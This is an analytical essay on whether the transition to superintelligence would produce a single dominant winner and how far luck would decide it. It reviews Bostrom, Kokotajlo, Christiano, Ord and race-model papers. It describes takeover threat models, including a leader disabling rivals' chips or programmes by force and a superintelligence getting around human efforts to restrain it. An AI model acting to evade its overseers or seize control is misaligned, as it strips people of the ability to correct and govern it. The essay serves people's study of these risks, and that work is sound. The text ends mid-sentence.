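# Would one winner take all in the transition to superintelligence, and would chance decide who?

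## What the two claims say and the terms needed to judge them

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but several companies are openly trying to, including OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in India that early versions might be "only a couple of years away", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Many people call the transition the singularity. That word has several definitions, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* sets out four. In arguments about who would hold power afterwards, it usually means a period when AI drives progress so fast that what follows is hard to foresee.

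A common worry is that whoever happens to be in the right position when superintelligence arrives will decide how everyone else lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts of AI, gave a more careful version in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he argued, then "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. Unlike the popular version, this allows for as many as five companies. Kokotajlo also thinks that nobody can currently choose what those minds value, because nobody has worked out how to give an AI the goals its makers intend.

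### Lead, control and luck

The worry combines two claims, that one party would end up in control of the rest and that luck would decide which party. The claim about control has two steps, so there are three questions to answer. Would one party pull far ahead of the others? Would that lead give it control over them? And would luck decide which party it was?

These questions can have different answers in the same case. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Its lead is among the most durable in modern industry, yet ASML governs nobody, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, stops it from selling those machines to China. In a safe parliamentary seat, everybody knows months ahead who will win, so luck plays almost no part, but the winner still takes the whole seat. A football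 captain wins the toss before a match entirely by luck, but the prize is only a choice of ends.

So evidence on one of these questions rarely settles another. Even if leads among AI developers last only a few months, a party that acted at once might still gain control in that time. And if luck picks the leader, that matters much more if the leader goes on to rule everyone else than if it only gets a somewhat larger share of a market.

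### What "decided by chance" can mean

Someone who says chance decided an outcome may mean that nobody could have predicted it, that the winner did not earn it, or that a small event could have changed it. All three are true of a lottery, which is probably why people confuse them.

They can occur separately. In a hereditary monarchy, everyone can name the heir years in advance, but the heir has done nothing to earn the throne. A chess match between two equally strong grandmasters is hard to predict, but the winner earns the win by playing better. A coin already lying under a cup is unpredictable to anyone who has not looked, but no small event will change which side is up. On an evenly split committee whose chair has announced her casting vote, one person's choice decides the outcome, but everyone already knows what it will be.

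The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell described sensitivity to small events in terms of singular points. At these positions, a tiny deviation determines, in the words that Transpolitica quotes, "into which of two valleys we shall descend". Nobody can predict which it will be because nobody can measure the deviation finely enough. Social scientists use a related term, path dependence, when a final outcome depends on small early events whose effects are never averaged out by later ones.

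The different senses of chance lead to different conclusions about AI. A company might win because its researchers were better, in a race too close for anyone to forecast. A state might win because it already had most of the chips and capital. Outsiders could foresee that win years ahead, and the state's current leaders would have done little to bring it about. If small events, such as a decision to publish a method or a security lapse at one laboratory, can tip the outcome, small deliberate acts can too, and there is a case for acting early. If the winner merely failed to earn its position, the problem is legitimacy, and acting early does not particularly help.

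### From intelligence explosion to singleton

The idea that advances in AI could produce further advances goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The essay *Paths to singleton* quotes his conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

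Good's argument, as stated there, doesn't specify how fast the loop would run or whether several parties could run it at once. Both points bear on whether one winner would take all. *How far can AI jump*, a skeptic's post, says the fear of one AI taking over depends on an explosion so fast that everyone else is left behind. Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

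A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A six-month lead means the leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. So if growth speeds up, a follower could stay six months behind while the gap in capability widens.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". A participant in the online discussion of the book that Katja Grace opened in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This bar is so high that a country that could win any war with acceptable losses might still not meet it. The term describes an ability, which its holder might decline to use. Bostrom also argues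 that a fast takeoff would turn a modest lead into such an ability, but that argument is not part of the definition.

If the holder does use it, the result could be what Bostrom in 2006 called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton need not be a tyranny. One participant in the discussion on Grace's post pointed out that a singleton could block a few catastrophes and otherwise leave society alone.

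The alternative is a world with several centres of power, which writers on AI call multipolar. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a fairly stable balance among many AIs that compete and cooperate well into the singularity. This balance could be unpleasant, because the AIs might copy themselves until they reach the limit of the available energy and then face strong evolutionary selection. The milder form is an oligopoly, in which there are a few strong parties and none eliminates the others. It is also the form closest to Kokotajlo's ten minds.

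*Paths to singleton* distinguishes three possibilities. A singleton might be infeasible, so easy that one forms without anyone trying, or feasible only with extraordinary effort. In the last case, the belief that the winner takes all can itself cause a race, because a party that thinks a singleton is within reach has a reason to put resources into forming one first, or into stopping someone else, even when other uses would bring more short-run profit.

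Diffusion, the spread of a capability to followers through publication, imitation, hiring, purchase or theft, works against a lasting lead. Secrecy is only a partial defence. A developer that keeps its algorithms secret may still earn most by renting out its AI, which a rich rival could then use to build its own. Followers can also concentrate on methods they know to be effective, while the leader has to search without knowing what will work. *Paths to singleton* gives both as reasons why leading projects might stay close together. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already. This is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, so it is better evidence of insiders' fears than of actual theft.

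### Who the winner might be

The winner could be a company, a state, a small group inside either, or an AI system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

The answers depend on whether "one winner" means a country, a company or a few people. Participants in the 2014 discussion argued over whether the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Grace found it plausible that the country could have, but added that any small group involved would have found it hard. Superintelligence might remove that obstacle, since a group that controls enough capable AI needs fewer people to cooperate. So "America wins", "one American company wins" and "four people at that company win" are different predictions,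 and the part that luck plays in each may differ too. Chance may well decide which engineer has access to a system in the week that it becomes powerful enough, but the size of a country's economy doesn't depend on one month's luck.

### Three doctrines

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted the published views of researchers, executives and commentators into three groups. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company in London. They did not poll anyone, so the paper does not show how many experts hold each view.

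Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* think the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the supply of human experts will no longer limit progress, and even shortages of computing power might ease as AI speeds up chip design. From then on, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. They expect the leader to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The leader can then shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. The argument assumes that the system's builders can control it.

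Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest representative of this view. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues collect, he argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Few claims of this kind come with a date, but Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, once made a commercial version that did, and the date has now arrived. In a pitch deck for investors, it wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

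Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* accept most of that picture, including the speed and power of the technology, but reject the assumption about control. They expect someone to build superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to make it pursue its operators' goals. Because it would plan better than any human, it could get around human efforts to restrain it. Most goals it might have would require large amounts of energy and computing equipment, and its demand for these would sooner or later compete with human needs. If the adherents are right, the developer that builds superintelligence first gains nothing.

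People in the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, without ending the system of separate states or the basic shape of the economy. Many of them, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expect slower progress because they think scaling up current methods will not be enough and the timing of the missing breakthroughs is hard to predict. Others point to earlier waves of automation, which destroyed jobs and created new ones. In the version they presented at a conference in 2026, Amadori and colleagues also include the "intelligence curse" of Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in this group. Under this curse, a government able to draw its wealth from AI workers, as some draw it from oil, would have little reason to educate its people or respect their freedoms. A few owners could gain enormous wealth in that world without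 any of them ruling the others.

The survey acknowledges that its categories overlap. It puts essays by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under replacement, although Amodei has also written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage. Many adherents of dominance also assign a substantial probability to catastrophe.

On the dominance view, the answers to the questions about lead and control are both yes. The survey has almost nothing on luck, but luck could matter if the dominance argument is right. If even a small lead suffices, anything that shifts the order of the front-runners by a few weeks, including chance, could decide the outcome. This connects the two halves of the popular worry, that one winner would take all and that chance would decide who, but only if the argument about the growing gap is right.

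### What leaders said about winning in 2026

President Donald Trump gave a short version of the winner-takes-all view in September 2026. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI, wins", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) records. He did not say what the winner wins. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* adds that he thinks winning would itself help to deal with the risks. His administration had set the goal of winning an "AI race" a year earlier, as Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, the administration's coordinator, David Sacks, gave the reason that the country must win to remain the leading economic and military power, which is a claim about keeping a lead and falls far short of world domination.

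The heads of the AI laboratories mostly describe a single winner as a danger. At the Indian summit, Altman warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", Hindustan Times reported. In posts on 14 September he named two dangers. The first was losing control of the future to AI. The second, reported in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, was a person or company using an extraordinarily powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else. In a January essay, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might be too immature to wield it. Quartz described the essay as both a threat assessment and positioning by a company in the race. It seems fair to read all of these statements with that caution in mind.

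Altman's most specific remarks are second-hand. In October 2026 the technology publication The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises them. In the first, which Altman reportedly prefers, an international body could inspect frontier AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes. In the second, the main laboratories could merge their work. In the third, one developer could build an AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman called the third outcome terrible, but he evidently thought it plausible enough to raise with his employees. The following month OpenAI published *People must remain in control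 of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

At the October meeting, Altman also reportedly said that OpenAI had to avoid losing ground to its competitors. A month earlier, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had similarly argued that emergency regulation would mean losing "the race to China". A person can think a single winner would be terrible and still race because they fear somebody else will win.

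## Arguments about whether fast self-improvement leaves one project far ahead

Bostrom's argument for a single winner compares the leading project's lag over the next one with the length of the takeoff. In the past technology races he considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead, according to Grace's summary of his fifth chapter. A leader with that margin would finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else had started, but several projects would go through a thirty-year takeoff together.

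The outcome is harder to predict if takeoff lasts about a year. Bostrom thinks a follower that has already started its own takeoff could still end up far behind, because progress may speed up. If takeoff takes twelve months and most of the gain comes in the last three, a project that starts four months late will still be in the slow phase when the leader finishes.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If a follower moves along the same path as the leader, with a lag of L months and a capability doubling time of d months, the leader is more capable by a factor of

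2^(L/d)

If one project trails the leader by four months, the leader is 1.26 times as capable when capability doubles every twelve months, 2 times when it doubles every four months and 16 times when it doubles every month.

The formula assumes that each project speeds up on its own schedule, because its own AI does its research. A speed-up that reaches every project on the same day shortens the leader's lead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead while capability doubles every twelve months, and then a new chip goes on sale that lets both projects double their capability every month. The leader stays 1.26 times as capable as its rival, but its lead shrinks from four months to about ten days. So a fast takeoff widens the gap only if the gains stay with the project that made them. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about whether the gains would stay there.

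A factor of 16 is also a weaker guide to power than it seems, partly because capability has no natural unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the 16 refers to efficiency, the leader can run sixteen times as many copies of an AI on the same chips, which is useful but doesn't make any copy sixteen times as clever.

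Another reason is that the leader may not control everything its AI does. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties have bought or rented them and use them for their own ends. She thinks this is how new technologies usually turn out. Bostrom himself distinguishes the group that builds an AI from the group that controls it, and expects governments that see an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects or take them over. A large project is easier to monitor or take over than a small one that has been secret from the start.

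### Can one project outgrow everyone else?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued on a blog in 2008 about whether one project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could keep the gains without sharing them. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and it wouldn't need to trade with anybody, so one project might overtake the world before others could react. Hanson also expected AI to make growth much faster, but across the whole economy, as happened with farming and industry. He argued that useful inventions come from many places and their owners sell them or fail to keep them secret, so a single project could pull far ahead only by out-inventing everybody it normally learns from.

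Hanson later described the dispute as being about whether any "architectural" innovations are left to find, which Grace takes to mean single innovations with a very large effect. Hanson doubted it. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more. That experience is relevant, but it ended in the 1990s, long before anyone built the large neural networks behind current systems.

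Grace raised a similar doubt by asking her readers why investing intelligence to get more intelligence should produce an explosion, when investing money to get more money produces steady growth. One reader answered that improving one's own mind would be a new field of investment. He added that modern economic growth, which looks steady to us, would look explosive to people in a premodern society. I. J. Good's loop could therefore be real and still resemble a very fast economy with many participants more than a single runaway machine.

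Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against a single winner in a guest contribution to the same post. He said that a small group with a better technology normally does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so the others catch up. The group also usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is more useful when it is widely used. In war, selling may arm an enemy, but countries then form coalitions and share technology within them until only a handful of factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to produce a single winner therefore has to explain why AI would differ from most technologies.

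A small project would need an unusually large jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive. He added in the discussion that even then it would have only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. This objection gets weaker as AI companies grow. A developer that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to match the size of Christiano's hypothetical team after its 10,000-fold increase.

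One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from the world or overpower a few armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a rich firm's assets by force. But he accepted that a very fast change in capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He also described how a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource. He considered this unlikely, and thought that clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely still.

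Bostrom and Christiano disagree mainly about how sudden the change will be. Christiano expects continuous progress, in which each better AI arrives in a world already changed by a slightly worse one. Continuous progress can still be quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which has no jumps but is very steep. Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A four-month lead is about a ninth of that three-year period, which is a large commercial advantage but leaves the follower with strong AI of its own.

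### Kokotajlo's case for a winner in a slow takeoff

In 2019 Christiano described the future he expected as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that description but argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No state ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals, which is why several great powers kept each other in check. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth would take between about four months and three years, and an AI project might well keep a lead of that length.

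Kokotajlo imagined a set of projects that each produce innovations and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use what others publish, so the project with the most hoarded innovations has the most overall, even if the rest of the world invents far more. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader hoards 10 and the second project hoards 9. After five years the leader has 550 and the second project has 545. The gap grows every year, but it's less than 1 percent of either project's total. The leader gets far ahead only if its private innovations also speed up its own research, which Kokotajlo expected.

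He also argued that the secrets would last, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He added that a leader wouldn't have to sell its technology to survive, since investors and parent companies were already funding AI laboratories that lost money year after year.

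In Kokotajlo's central scenario, the lead narrows to six months. He equated this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

Christiano replied in the comments that hoarding technology is expensive, because companies that let others use their technology get paid for it and spend the money on more research. A project that refuses to sell falls behind in computing power. This happens quickly in a fast-growing economy, because the investors who could afford to support the project one year will be relatively poor a few years later. A project with more computing power than everybody else combined would already account for a large part of world spending, and he thought it would then be better described as a coalition of states.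 He agreed, though, that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates.

Another reader objected that the thirty-year figure comes from large countries and doesn't apply to small projects. The objection seems sound, because a project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income has to double its income about seventeen times to match the world's, and Kokotajlo's naval examples don't show how it would do so.

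Two suggestions in the discussion restore some support for his argument by making a lasting lead more plausible. A company can earn income by selling the use of its AI while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also tax an economy that AI has made much richer and spend the money on a secret project, which would then keep pace with the economy without selling anything. The tax suggestion makes a state more likely to win than a start-up.

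Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He still thought a slow takeoff could end with one project dominant, but he now thought this was less likely the more projects shared in the takeoff. This fits the arithmetic of a shared speed-up.

### When improvement feeds itself

All of these arguments depend on how much AI can speed up its own development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among the skeptics, who find that arguments for a singularity often rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth or what more intelligence would achieve in practice. A common reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more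 and more research effort.

Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Ord shows how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labor. Then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time.

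Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C · A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, because the exponent 1+λ−β is then above 1. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 19 percent less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, so growth slows and the explosion does not last.

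The skeptics' evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero, but not that it is greater than λ, which would stop an explosion once AI does the research. Their case is stronger if AI can't replace everything else research needs.

The equation also suggests that a leader with a few months' head start could lose to a rival with much more computing power. Progress depends on C as well as A, so with λ at 0.7, a follower with ten times as much computing power improves five times as fast as a leader with equally efficient software.

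### Generation time

Ord thinks equations like these make an explosion look easier than it is, because they treat improvement as continuous. A real AI has to improve in rounds. It designs a change, someone or something builds and trains the new system, and only then can the new system start on the next change. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. This happens only because the time per doubling shrinks toward zero. If it can't fall below, say, a week, only a finite number of doublings fit into four years, so the total gain may be large but is still finite.

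Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to grow without limit. The gain in each generation can stay the same or even shrink, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. Generation times that shrink toward zero too slowly still add up to an infinite total, as they do if successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on.

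Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their own training, but Ord notes that they didn't expect the shortening to continue forever either.

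A project could still win, because it doesn't need infinite capability to get far ahead. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over more of the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times reach their minimum, and finally level off. If self-improvement only made each project ten times faster, a doubling time of twelve months would fall to 1.2 months, and a four-month lead would put a project ahead by a factor of ten. Ord says self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

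If both projects level off at the same limit, such as what silicon chips can do or what can be learned from the available training data, the follower gets there four months after the leader and the gap closes. The leader would be far ahead only temporarily, and would have to turn that lead into lasting control before the follower caught up. Ord mentions, however, that an intelligence explosion might stall early because of flaws in the AI that started it, in which case two projects could end up at different levels.

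His results suggest that a winner would be hard to predict. Whether growth is heading for a singularity depends on its entire future course, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 the next and then 30, many economists' models would imply a singularity, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would never reach one. Near the borderline, very small differences lead to completely different outcomes, and existing measures of AI are far too rough to detect those differences.

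### Computing power and other bottlenecks

AI research depends on experiments that run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that experiments took most of the rest. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power, using differences in the prices of the two, but the result was inconclusive.

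There is some evidence that better algorithms need bigger computers before they help much. A study that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that algorithms for pretraining improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once the supply of computing power stopped growing. But it's possible that researchers found methods suited to large computers because they had large computers, and would otherwise have found different methods.

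AI might also be good at only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It may look like the start of an explosion, and the first project to have one would be ahead for a while, but its rivals could have the same spurt later and be limited by the same process.

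Growth in computing power would also increase the amount of AI research, even if software progress did not accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running it improves about tenfold. Together, these would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. At that rate, a four-month lead would give the leader about 2.9 times the follower's AI workforce. This is a sizable advantage, but part of it comes from buying chips, so a follower with more money could reduce it.

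### How strong the loop is in 2026

Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and he and his co-authors have made the most direct attempt to measure whether improvement already feeds itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. It would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

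(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

One estimate of the return to research comes from comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. In Ord's version of the equation, this would make λ and β equal, which is the border between an explosion and a fizzle.

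The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to that score. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, so seven points make research less than twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the loop is getting stronger and could cross the threshold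 soon.

Both numbers are uncertain. The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency is growing, and estimates of that range from 3 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But the 9 percent depends on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain comes to only about 4 percent per point.

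Much of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves, which have commercial reasons to present their models as useful. These are the main figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected:

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain from Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic |
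| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research | 64 percent in April 2026, against 50 percent for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Internal coding AI's share of research computing power | 100 times larger after six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of their own productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

The figures all point the same way, but none of them measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows that the company considers AI worth the computing power it uses, but not how much the company gains from it. In the laboratories' own tests, their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but fail most complex debugging problems.

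Even a self-sustaining self-improvement loop might not produce the broad superiority that a single winner would need. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that, at least at first, AI will accelerate in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and improve more slowly elsewhere. A project could then be far ahead in writing efficient code but only slightly ahead in running a company or planning a military campaign. They warn that if the acceleration did become broad, small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

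Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was answering a different question, since such an AI might build its successor no faster than people do.

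## Mathematical models of a race: who wins and how far chance decides

Even if self-improvement carries the leader far ahead, that doesn't settle who the leader will be or how much luck is involved. Economists have modelled contests of this kind since around 1980, when they studied companies racing for a patent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds its model of AI developers on that work, by Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta, Joseph Stiglitz and others. In the simplest patent race, each developer has a constant chance per year of making the breakthrough, however long it has already been trying. If developer i has the rate λᵢ, the probability that it wins is

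λᵢ / Σλ

which is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

Suppose three developers have success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a year. The rates add up to 1, so the first success takes a year on average, and the developers win 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The strongest developer is the most likely to win, but it loses half of all races. If chips, money and talent determine the rates, then they determine each developer's probability of winning, but chance still decides which one wins.

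The winner can expect to be alone for only about 1.7 years, or 20 months, before another developer succeeds. This is an average of three cases, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. If the strongest developer wins, the other two are still searching at a combined rate of 0.5 per year, so the next success takes another two years on average. It takes 1.4 years if the second developer wins and 1.25 years if the third does. The actual time varies a lot, and even the strongest developer, if it wins, has a 39 percent chance of losing its monopoly within a year.

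The expected lead of 20 months holds only if the followers' rates stay the same after the first success. If that success shows them what works and doubles their rates, the expected lead falls to 10 months. If all three developers had been ten times as fast from the start, the expected lead would be only two months, but the odds of winning would be the same, because they depend on the ratio of the rates rather than their absolute size.

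Luck can also matter much more in deciding which company wins than which country wins. If the two strongest developers in the example are in the same country, that country wins 80 percent of the time, even though neither company has more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

A constant chance of success is a strong assumption because it means that past work never brings a developer closer to the breakthrough. If the breakthrough takes many steps, good and bad luck partly cancel out. If one of two developers is 1.5 times as fast as the other, it wins 60 percent of the time in a race with one step, 81 percent with ten equal steps and 99.8 percent with a hundred. Chance therefore matters more if superintelligence needs one hard idea than if it needs a long series of small improvements. Luck can still decide a long race if an early success makes the later steps easier, which is a form of path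 dependence.

### What a small advantage is worth

Models of AI races often skip the individual steps and use a contest function, which turns a difference in capability directly into a chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use this one for two states:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

P is the frontrunner's chance of winning, Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is the amount of uncertainty. With an advantage of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 99 percent of the time if σ is 0.02, 73 percent if σ is 0.1 and 62 percent if σ is 0.2. Capability is measured in the same units as safety, which runs from 0 to 1, so an advantage of 0.1 equals what a state could gain by giving up a tenth of full safety.

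Emery-Xu, Park and Trager had already used the same function in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), with a parameter m, equal to 1/σ, that they call decisiveness. They expect it to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. On that view, the strongest developer would usually win a race to scale up known methods, but the race would be closer to a lottery if superintelligence needs a missing breakthrough, as LeCun thinks.

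σ measures uncertainty about who will win. The two states' chances always add up to 1, so somebody wins however large σ is, and each state's chance approaches 50 percent as σ grows. Roussel and his co-authors instead interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which their formula doesn't express.

The model could include doubt about whether anyone can succeed by multiplying both chances by q, the probability that superintelligence is possible. If a failed race leaves the states no worse off than a failed pause, this wouldn't change what either state should do, because q reduces the expected gains and losses from racing in the same proportion. The paper concludes that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes restraint more attractive, but its mathematics supports this only for doubt about who would win.

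### Four strategic worlds

In this model, each state chooses between racing and pausing. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, but if that state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states get −C, where C can be greater than 1 because extinction may be worse than victory is good.

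"Pausing" is a misleading name, because when both states pause, the payoff formula still has one of them winning, with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to a perfectly safe race than to a moratorium, and resources and luck still determine the winner.

Let s be the safety level of a racing state (0.85 here) and p a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

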